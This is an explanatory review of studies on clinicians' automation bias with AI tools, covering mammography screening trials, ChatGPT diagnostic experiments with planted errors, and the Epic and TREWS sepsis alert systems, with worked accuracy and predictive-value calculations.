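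Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but it hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of the reading. Radiologists therefore searched the image themselves before seeing the AI's marks.

The trial deliberately showed radiologists the score early to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should be slower to recall women with low scores, because cancer is rare among them, and should look harder when scores are high, because cancer is more common. The trial tried to use the same tendency to be influenced that misled readers in the laboratory.

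| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among those recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29 per cent more cancers (95 per cent confidence interval 9 to 51) with 44 per cent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Radiologists recalled 38.9 per cent of the 655 women the software labelled extra-high risk, although they had been instructed to recall most of them.

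### Cancers that appeared after screening

Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (*Lancet*, January 2026).

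There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The researchers aimed to show that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent. The upper limit, an 18 per cent increase, meets that test but does not establish that AI lowered the rate. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", but the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it could easily be chance.

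Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. With AI, screening found 338 of 420 cancers, and the other 82 appeared later. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall, was 98.5 per cent in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, rather than from the 11 fewer that appeared afterwards. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by far more than 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until at least the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and finding those would be overdiagnosis. It is encouraging that most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and that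 the group with AI had no more low-grade in situ cancers (which have not spread into surrounding tissue) than the group without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths.

The trial used one AI product and one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, and nearly all of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. It therefore included almost no inexperienced readers, the group that did worst in Dratsch's experiment.

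### How both results can be true

Readers can miss more of the AI's errors and still find more cancers overall, so the trial and the experiments do not conflict. The joint-accuracy formula shows why. For women with cancer, let *a* be the share of cancers that the AI flags, *c* the share of flagged cancers that readers find and *w* the share of unflagged cancers that they find.

Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, pooled nine studies and estimated that AI working alone detects about 73 per cent of cancers. Suppose that AI changes *w* as much as it did in the British experiment, from 71 to 39 per cent, and that it also raises *c* from 75 to 96 per cent. Among 1,000 women with cancer, the readers would find:

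| | Of 730 cancers the AI flags | Of 270 cancers the AI misses | Of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers without AI | 548 | 192 | 740 |
| Readers with AI | 701 | 105 | 806 |

The totals are close to the trial's 73.8 and 80.5 per cent. Readers with AI miss 87 cancers they would have found alone, but they find 153 they would have overlooked. The values of *c* are chosen to fit the trial, and the value of *w* comes from ten readers in a laboratory, so this is an illustration, not an estimate of what happened in Sweden. It shows that severe automation bias is compatible with the trial's result.

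False alarms are consistent with the same explanation. Ciurescu and colleagues put the specificity of AI alone at about 92 per cent. Among 1,000 women screened, about eight of whom have cancer, such a system would miss about two cancers and wrongly flag about 75 healthy women. Most of its errors would therefore be false alarms, which the Swedish radiologists were good at rejecting. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see only about ten cancers that the AI had missed, whereas Dratsch's radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 40 cases.

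The benefit depends on how accurate the AI is. If readers behaved as in the table but the AI flagged only 60 per cent of cancers, they would do no better than without it. Ciurescu and colleagues found that accuracy varied so much between studies that a hospital cannot assume the average applies to its own patients. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system at 12 British sites, where its outputs did not influence care. The new mammograms differed so much from the earlier ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold for flagging a cancer. A screening programme therefore needs to check the software's error rate locally before it can expect results like Sweden's.

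### How often readers catch what the AI misses

The published MASAI results do not show how often radiologists found cancers to which the software had given a low score. They give the total number of cancers found in each group, and the AI group's total of 338 could include most of the cancers the software missed or almost none. The researchers also did not run the software on mammograms in the group without AI, so they could not check how often readers there found cancers that it would have scored low. Even if they had, the comparison would have mixed the effect of the software with the effect of fewer readers, because most women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

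Such misses might explain why screening with AI found fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 against 40), which can be hard to see on a mammogram, even though it found more cancers of most types. Hernström and colleagues considered whether AI tends to give lobular cancers low scores, but an earlier study did not support that, and the difference could be due to chance.

Radiologists also learn little about such misses from their daily work. A radiologist who wrongly clears a woman with a low score may not learn of the mistake until she develops symptoms, if at all. Radiologists do learn the results for women they recall, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that they may have come to trust the AI more as these results came in. Detection rose by 20 per cent in an early analysis of the first 80,000 women and by 29 per cent in the full trial.

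Some direct evidence comes from Germany's screening programme, where Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 sites for *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). The researchers, some of whom worked for the software's maker, Vara, ran the software on every mammogram, but only radiologists who chose to use a special viewer saw the results.

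The viewer labelled more than half of all mammograms "normal". As a safety net, it also showed an alert when a radiologist cleared a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious. The alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the viewer and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 per cent (5.7 to 30.8), and recalled slightly fewer women.

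The safety net alerted radiologists 2,233 times. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts, and 204 of the women concerned had cancer. The software thus helped radiologists correct errors in ordinary practice, although the other radiologist reading the same mammogram might have found some of those cancers anyway.

The AI can also err by labelling a mammogram "normal" when the woman has cancer. Among mammograms with that label, screening found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 (20 of 154,891) when at least one radiologist used the viewer, and 2.3 per 10,000 (25 of 107,164) when neither did. Automation bias would produce this difference if the label made radiologists less watchful.

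Other figures from the study count against this interpretation. Radiologists sent about 5 per cent of "normal" mammograms to a consensus meeting in both groups, and recalled slightly more of these women when someone had used the viewer. Radiologists who had stopped looking carefully would probably have sent fewer. They also decided case by case whether to use the viewer, so the mammograms in the two groups may have differed. There were only 45 cancers in all, and the study has no count of those that appeared after screening, so it can't show whether the label caused radiologists to miss any.

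A randomised trial could answer the question by running the software on every mammogram, hiding the results from readers in one group and keeping the number of readers the same in both. After two years of follow-up, the researchers could identify the cancers the software had missed and compare how many each group of readers had found.

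## Wrong advice from an AI assistant, and attempts to stop physicians following it

Researchers can study how doctors respond to wrong diagnostic advice by putting errors into written advice, then comparing doctors who receive it with doctors who receive the correct version. They know from the start which advice is wrong, whereas radiologists may wait two years to learn that software missed a cancer. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran such a trial with ChatGPT in the summer of 2025.

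### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Every case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which physicians could consult or ignore, and they could also use conventional reference sources. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians and left all six unchanged for the other 22.

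The marking scheme rewarded reasoning as well as the final answer. Under the scheme in *Trust or Verify?* (2025), the trial's registration, physicians listed three possible diagnoses and earned a point for each plausible one. They also earned up to two points for findings that supported a diagnosis and up to two for findings against it. The final diagnosis earned two points if it was the best answer and one if it was reasonable, and the next steps for investigating the patient were scored on a similar scale. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

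| | Correct advice in all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Adjusted difference, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (10.0 to 26.6) |

The intervals are those in the preprint. They are wide because the trial was small, but they are far from zero.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because both groups received correct advice in three cases. If the planted errors did not affect scores on those three, the reasoning score dropped by about 28 points on the other three. The averages also include physicians who never saw the errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores dropped by about 40 points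 per altered case.

Scores varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7 in the other group). That would be expected if some physicians noticed the errors and others did not.

### Whether the label "AI" matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the ordinary effect of wrong information, not one specific to automation. A mistaken laboratory result or a misleading referral letter would also worsen doctors' diagnoses, and nobody would call that automation bias.

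The trial can't resolve this objection, because it compared wrong advice with right advice and all of it came from ChatGPT. To test for automation bias, researchers would need to give the same advice to two more groups, one with the errors and one without, and tell both that a colleague had written it. Suppose the errors lowered scores by 28 points when physicians thought the advice came from ChatGPT and by 25 when they thought it came from a colleague. Only 3 of the 28 points would then be due to believing that a machine wrote it.

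A group given no advice would also help, because it would show whether the errors misled physicians or only deprived them of the help that correct advice would have given. In a similar trial, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians in Pakistan scored 42.6 per cent with conventional resources alone. Physicians in Qazi's trial appear to have scored about 60 per cent on the cases with planted errors. If the cases in the two trials were equally hard, even the altered advice was better than none, perhaps because much of it was still correct. But the cases may have differed in difficulty, so this comparison is only a reason to include a no-advice group in a future trial.

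An older experiment came close to the test that Zwaan's objection requires. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as from an AI system. Wrong advice significantly lowered the physicians' accuracy, whether or not it was labelled as AI advice.

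This result supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although it doesn't show that the effect was the same size under both labels. The study also tested only the label, and a chatbot differs from a colleague in other ways that might matter more, such as giving a fluent answer about every patient within seconds.

Which remedies are likely to work depends on whether doctors follow wrong advice because it comes from an AI or would follow any plausible advice, which is disputed. If they would follow any plausible advice, warning them about AI will do little, and they will need better ways to check advice from every source.

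### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors in practice also see what happens to their patients, so they might learn that an AI system is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments with 223 people who described themselves as doctors on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants.

Each participant treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease, one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The participant chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

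In the first experiment, with 105 participants, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it. In the second, with 118 participants, 70 per cent recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

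| Experiment | AI's label | Patients given the drug | Average rating of the drug | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug | High sensitivity | 89.3% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Effective drug | Low sensitivity | 55.7% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug | High sensitivity | 78.3% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug | Low sensitivity | 36.8% | 47.2 | 0 |

In the first experiment, participants who followed the label withheld an effective drug from patients who needed it. Each group had 30 patients, and participants treated about ten fewer of those labeled "low sensitivity". Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, about five more of those ten would have recovered if treated.

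Acting on the label also made it look correct. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, only because more of the "high sensitivity" patients got the drug. A doctor who counted recoveries in each group would conclude that the AI was right. To discover the error, the doctor had to compare recovery rates among treated patients in the two groups, but many participants had treated few "low sensitivity" patients.

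This can't be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, the recovery rate was the same whatever the participants did, yet they still rated the useless drug about 20 points higher for patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive.

But the label caused only part of their mistake. Even for "low sensitivity" patients, participants gave the useless drug an average rating of 47. People often believe that a treatment works when most patients recover anyway, so participants would probably have made much of this error without any AI.

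Vinas and colleagues had earlier run the same task with members of the public, without describing the classification as AI-based, and found the same pattern. Like Gaube's result, this suggests that people would also follow a wrong classification from a source other than AI. But neither new experiment included a group that saw the labels attributed to a person or a group that saw no labels.

The task was very artificial, since real doctors know something about the disease they are treating and have more to go on than a label. The researchers also told participants nothing about whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the AI may have been sensible at the start, when participants had no other information. But participants' ratings still followed the label after 60 patients, when they did have other information. The experiments are good evidence that outcomes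 do not automatically correct a doctor's trust in an AI system, but poor evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

### Training in the limits of AI

If doctors don't reliably learn from outcomes, a hospital might teach them about AI errors in advance. Every participant in Qazi's trial had taken the 20-hour course, which included critical evaluation of AI output, so this kind of training is not enough to prevent the problem. The course may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group, so nobody knows whether physicians without it would have lost more than 14 points.

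Training might also help doctors to use correct advice. The 58 trained physicians in the similar Pakistani trial scored 71.4 per cent with an unaltered language model and 42.6 per cent without it, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2). This trial also trained everyone, so the difference measures the effect of the model rather than the training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so even trained users did not take full advantage of its advice.

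The best evidence about teaching itself still comes from Skitka's simulated flying task, in which instruction about automation bias reduced the number of wrong directives people followed by about a third. To find out whether a course works, a hospital would have to assign doctors to it at random, then test them on both correct and incorrect advice.

### Warnings beside each recommendation

After a course of general advice about language models, a doctor still has to judge each particular recommendation. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) therefore tested a nudge, a change in how information appears that steers people's choices without removing any option. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they randomly assigned physicians with AI training to see ChatGPT's recommendations with or without the nudge.

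The nudge had two parts, which the trial's registration describes. When a physician opened the recommendation, the top of the panel showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical datasets. Below this, a coloured signal showed how much confidence to place in the advice on the current case. The researchers calculated it from the average rating given by three other language models, each from a different family:

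- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy
- orange if it was at or above that accuracy but below 100 per cent
- green if it was 100 per cent

For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85 per cent, an average rating of 70 would produce a red signal and an average rating of 95 would produce an orange one. The orange signal was meant to keep physicians alert even when the advice was probably right, and even green signals came with a warning.

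Seventy-two physicians each assessed six cases, and this time both groups received deliberate errors in three of them. According to the preprint's abstract, physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could therefore be anything from trivial to very large. This is still the most encouraging result for any remedy in these studies, because the trial was randomised and the nudge would be cheap to add to existing software.

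The design may also have made errors easier to detect than they would be in practice. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same mistakes. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, perhaps because a case is misleading or the medical literature is wrong, models trained on similar text may make the same one. The signal would then be green for a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no signal.

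The reported result is also an average over correct and incorrect advice, so it could hide a drop in scores when the advice was correct. Physicians could have gained 7.6 points on average by scoring 15.2 points higher on the three cases with errors and the same on the others. They could also have scored 25.2 points higher on the cases with errors and 10 points lower on the others, because the orange and red signals made them doubt good advice.

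Those two possibilities would have very different effects in a hospital where only 5 per cent of the advice was wrong:

| Effect on cases with wrong advice | Effect on cases with correct advice | Average in the trial (half wrong) | Average in the hospital (5% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +16.2 | −1 | +7.6 | −0.1 |
| +25.2 | −10 | +7.6 | −8.2 |

At that error rate, losing a single point on cases with correct advice would cancel the benefit. The nudge might cause no such loss, and a green signal might even make physicians more willing to accept good advice. Separate results for cases with correct and wrong advice would show whether the nudge helps overall.

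### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another common proposal, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, is to make doctors record their own judgement before the software shows its answer. One reason to expect this to help is that the intensive care doctors in Festor's simulation, who rejected most of the unsafe doses, had made their own decision first.

Xu and colleagues' 2026 experiment on skin disease provides more direct evidence because it varied whether people saw the AI's recommendation before or after deciding for themselves. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university article on the research, reports that both physicians and lay people deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, particularly when a language model's explanation came first. But more deference is harmful only when the AI is wrong, so this finding alone doesn't show that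 physicians diagnose better when they decide first.

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026) reports a less favourable result. Neely (2026) summarises the study in *A human in the loop is not a control*. The researchers asked 48 physicians to classify heart sounds with help from an AI system whose reliability fell in steps from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally 0. In the last block of the experiment, they deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues.

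The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so physicians could answer correctly only by overriding it. They therefore overrode it more often than not, which is much better than always following it. But they were less accurate than the AI when it was working well and followed it too often when it was always wrong, which suggests that they had trouble telling when it was reliable.

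Only six physicians (12.5 per cent) volunteered that the system had become worse, although its advice was now wrong every time. Even when the researchers asked directly, only 18 (37.5 per cent) said so. A hospital that relies on staff to report a failing system would have received few complaints.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not improve physicians' performance. In the last block, physicians who did so were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. It is unclear why thinking independently would make anyone more likely to follow bad advice. Physicians who were unsure of their first answer may have treated the AI's answer as a correction. The difference may also be due to chance, since the 48 participants made up two small groups and Neely reports no interval for the difference.

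The result is therefore weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but better evidence that a hospital can't assume it will help. Neely notes that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training, that they did a single diagnostic task in a laboratory, and that most real systems fail more gradually. A gradual failure would probably be even harder to notice.

### Changing the order of work

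Physicians could accept or reject the heart-sound system's answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a more elaborate arrangement in which the doctor and the AI each assessed a case and the software then compared the two assessments.

The researchers wrote detailed instructions that made GPT-4 behave this way. It listed five possible diagnoses and seven next steps, then produced a table showing which diagnoses came from the doctor, the AI or both, with evidence for and against each. The doctor could question GPT-4 before giving a final answer.

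Seventy US physicians, nearly all internal medicine specialists, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group of 27 entered each case into the AI system and saw its assessment before giving their own. The other 43 first completed their own assessment with conventional resources, pasted it into the system with the case, and then decided whether to revise it.

| | Average score | Gain over no AI, in percentage points (95% interval) |
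|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75% | |
| AI before the physician's assessment | 85% | 9.9 (4.7 to 15) |
| AI after the physician's assessment | 82% | 6.8 (4.0 to 9.6) |
| AI alone | 87% | |

(The paper's summary gives 90 per cent for AI alone, which appears to be the median.)

The overall difference between the two orders was 3.0 percentage points in favour of seeing the AI first (−1.7 to 7.6), which could easily be chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. But only four of the 19 marks per case were for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient directly. On those four, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16).

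This fits Xu's finding that people defer more when the AI goes first. GPT-4 alone scored higher than physicians without it, and the researchers had planted no errors, so physicians who relied on it more would tend to score better. If half of the recommendations had been wrong, as in Qazi's trial, the same tendency might have reversed the result. Everett's trial supports using this system early in a diagnosis when its advice is good, but it doesn't show which order protects patients when the advice is bad.

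The group that assessed the case first provides some information about harm, because the researchers could compare each physician's answers before and after seeing the AI's output. The score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12, mostly by a single point out of four. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from simply looking at the case again.

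Asking the physician to go first also made the AI's advice less independent, because GPT-4 did not always follow its instructions to ignore the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues examined 29 cases from each group. GPT-4's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases when it had seen them beforehand, compared with 3 per cent when it had not.

A second opinion that repeats the doctor's own ideas may give false reassurance, especially if the doctor is wrong. This should be fairly easy to fix. The software could send the case to the model without the doctor's assessment and hold the model's answer until the doctor has finished. The two opinions would then be independent, and the model could compare them.

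Everett and colleagues credit the design for the benefit, because an earlier trial with the same cases had found that ordinary GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' scores. The model working alone did about equally well in both trials, so a better model probably isn't the explanation. However, 32 per cent of physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8 per cent in the new one, and this difference in experience could explain some of the improvement. To isolate the effect of the design, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to the ordinary or the customised version.

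### Judging a remedy on right and wrong advice

Like an explanation, a remedy has to prevent more harm from wrong advice than it loses in benefit from right advice. None of the remedies above has results that show both effects separately.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer 16 dermatology questions each. After each answer, they showed the physician a response from CORA, a language-model assistant that searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and links its answers to these sources. The physician could then change the answer.

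Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. To separate the two kinds of behaviour, the researchers looked at the cases in which following CORA would change whether the answer was right:

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | What the physician should do | How often the physician did it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
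| Wrong | Right | 171 | Adopt CORA's answer | 64.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | Keep the first answer | 64.6% |

The two rates are almost the same, but the physicians had far more opportunities to benefit from CORA's advice than to be misled by it. They abandoned a right answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times, so a perfect remedy would prevent 17 wrong decisions. If the same remedy reduced physicians' adoption of correct advice from 64 to 54 per cent, it would lose 17 correct decisions from the top row and cancel the gain.

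A trial with many planted errors hides this loss. If the numbers in the table were reversed, with 48 chances to benefit and 171 to be misled, the same remedy would save about 60 decisions and lose about five. Researchers have a good reason to plant errors, because natural ones are too rare to study in a small trial, but they then need to report the results for right and wrong advice separately. Readers can combine the two results using the error rate of the system they plan to buy.

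CORA's links to sources show that a feature can help physicians accept correct advice but also make them less likely to reject wrong advice. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 76.9 per cent of the time if they judged that at least one source supported it, and 34.0 per cent if they judged that none did. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer 34.8 per cent of the time if they judged that at least one source supported CORA, and 92.0 per cent if they judged that none did.

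The last two figures come from only 23 and 25 decisions, and the researchers did not randomise whether a source appeared to support the answer. Physicians already inclined to accept CORA's answer may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the sources were useful on average. CORA's answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time when most of the physicians who rated the question thought at least one source supported that answer, and 65.8 per cent of the time otherwise. Telling physicians to ignore the sources would therefore remove useful evidence as well as misleading evidence.

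Hospitals could measure how often their own staff accept wrong AI advice and how often they reject correct advice. Neely proposes that organisations plant known errors among the outputs people review and count how many the reviewers catch. In a hospital, someone would have to reveal each planted error before it could affect a patient. The test would also need to count rejections of correct outputs, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

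## Sepsis alerts that clinicians ignored or acted on

Hospital staff who get too many false alarms can end up dismissing nearly every alert, including the correct ones. Several hospitals have had this problem with sepsis alert software, and a few have largely avoided it.

Sepsis damages organs, and one in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes. Federal agencies also judge US hospitals on their sepsis rates. Hospitals therefore want software that monitors every patient's record and raises the alarm before a doctor would.

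### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan

Epic Systems, which supplies record software to more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. The model scores each patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis (67 per cent). Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

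The model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but 660 of them got antibiotics promptly under ordinary care. The alert could have sped up treatment for only the other 183.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told the University of Michigan that the gap between the two AUCs came from how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that the study was hypothetical and left out the tuning a hospital should do first.

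A second Michigan study supported Singh's explanation. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that the model's accuracy in that study was 87 per cent over the whole stay, 63 per cent on data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and 53 per cent, little better than guessing, on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. Jenna Wiens, who also worked on the heat-map trial, suspects that the patient data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). As with asthma in the pneumonia model, the software had apparently learned from how doctors treat patients as well as from the disease.

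### How many patients staff must check

For a nurse, the important number is the positive predictive value (PPV), the probability that a patient who triggers an alert has sepsis. It depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity and on the prevalence of sepsis, the share of patients who have it:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

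At Michigan, the model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent and a specificity of 83 per cent, and the prevalence of sepsis was 6.6 per cent. At those rates, 66 patients in 1,000 stays have sepsis, and the model flags 22 of them. It also flags 17 per cent of the other 934, or 159 patients. Staff must check 181 patients to find 22 with sepsis, or about eight for each true case. The positive predictive value (PPV) is therefore 12 per cent.

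PPV depends as much on prevalence as on the quality of the model. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the PPV would be 33 per cent on a ward where 20 per cent of patients had sepsis, or three flagged patients for each true case. If only 2 per cent had it, the PPV would fall below 4 per cent, or 26 flagged patients for each true case.

Eight is a generous figure because it includes patients whom clinicians were already treating. If we count only the 183 patients who were treated late, staff had to check 38 patients for each one the alert might have helped.

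### How staff learn to dismiss alerts

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to alerts after too many false or unnecessary ones. At Michigan's rates, a nurse who checks ten flagged patients has about a 28 per cent chance of finding no sepsis. After 20 patients, there is a 59 per cent chance that the alert could not have sped up treatment for any of them.

Clinicians also rarely see harm from ignoring an alert. Most ignored alerts are false, and even when one is true, the patient will usually get antibiotics on time anyway. The mammography readers followed wrong advice from software that was usually right. Nurses instead learn to dismiss sepsis alerts, because dismissal is the right decision about seven times in eight, but this habit can harm patients in the remaining cases.

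Reported response rates for most decision support systems are only 6 to 45 per cent of alerts, according to Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. At one large health system, staff acknowledged 13 per cent of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, which attributes the low rate partly to workload. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its Epic sepsis alerts in April 2020, a few weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* notes that even accurate alerts can be disruptive when staff are short of time.

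### Epic's revised model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. It did nearly as well (0.80 to 0.90) using only data from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test, so it depends much less on clinicians already suspecting sepsis.

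False alarms remain common. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of cases, the positive predictive value was between 13 and 26 per cent, counting each patient once. But the model scores each patient repeatedly. If every score above the threshold triggered an alert, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each one that came in the 12 hours before sepsis. Silencing repeats for eight hours after an alert would reduce the number but would not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

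The threshold score needed to detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues did not test whether either version saves lives.

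### TREWS and the page behind the alert

Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Across five hospitals, clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of its 31,591 alerts, and 73 per cent within three hours.

TREWS puts an icon beside the patient's name instead of interrupting with a pop-up. The icon opens a page that lists the measurements the model used and their values, with stars beside the most important ones. The clinician then confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until more information arrives. The software chooses which measurements to star by replacing one value at a time with the average for all patients and measuring how much the predicted risk changes. This is quick, but it can miss an important measurement when another carries similar information.

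TREWS also produced fewer false alarms:

| System | Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Patients checked per true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic version 1, Michigan | 6.6% | 33% | 83% | 12% | 8 |
| Epic version 2, Michigan | 4.1% | 60% | 83% | 13% | 8 |
| Epic version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 60% | 96% | 20% | 5 |
| TREWS, five hospitals | 2.1% | 82% | 95% | 25% | 4 |

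The comparison makes TREWS look better than it is, because its sensitivity figure counts alerts that appeared after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. The studies also defined sepsis differently. But TREWS flagged 7 per cent of patients, while Epic's first version flagged 18 per cent at Michigan, so TREWS users had fewer alerts to answer.

The clinicians' reviews were also useful. Of the alerts they evaluated, they confirmed 71 per cent of those for patients who met the study's definition of sepsis and only about 25 per cent of the others. One in four patients whose alerts they evaluated had sepsis, compared with half of those whose alerts they confirmed, although they missed 29 per cent of the true cases. These figures probably overstate how well the clinicians judged, because the definition partly depends on whether doctors ordered tests and treatment for infection, which they are more likely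 to do after confirming an alert.

### Whether quick confirmation saved lives

In 2022 Adams and colleagues reported on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. According to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, they found that when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. These figures imply death rates of about 14.3 per cent with confirmation within three hours and 17.6 per cent without it.

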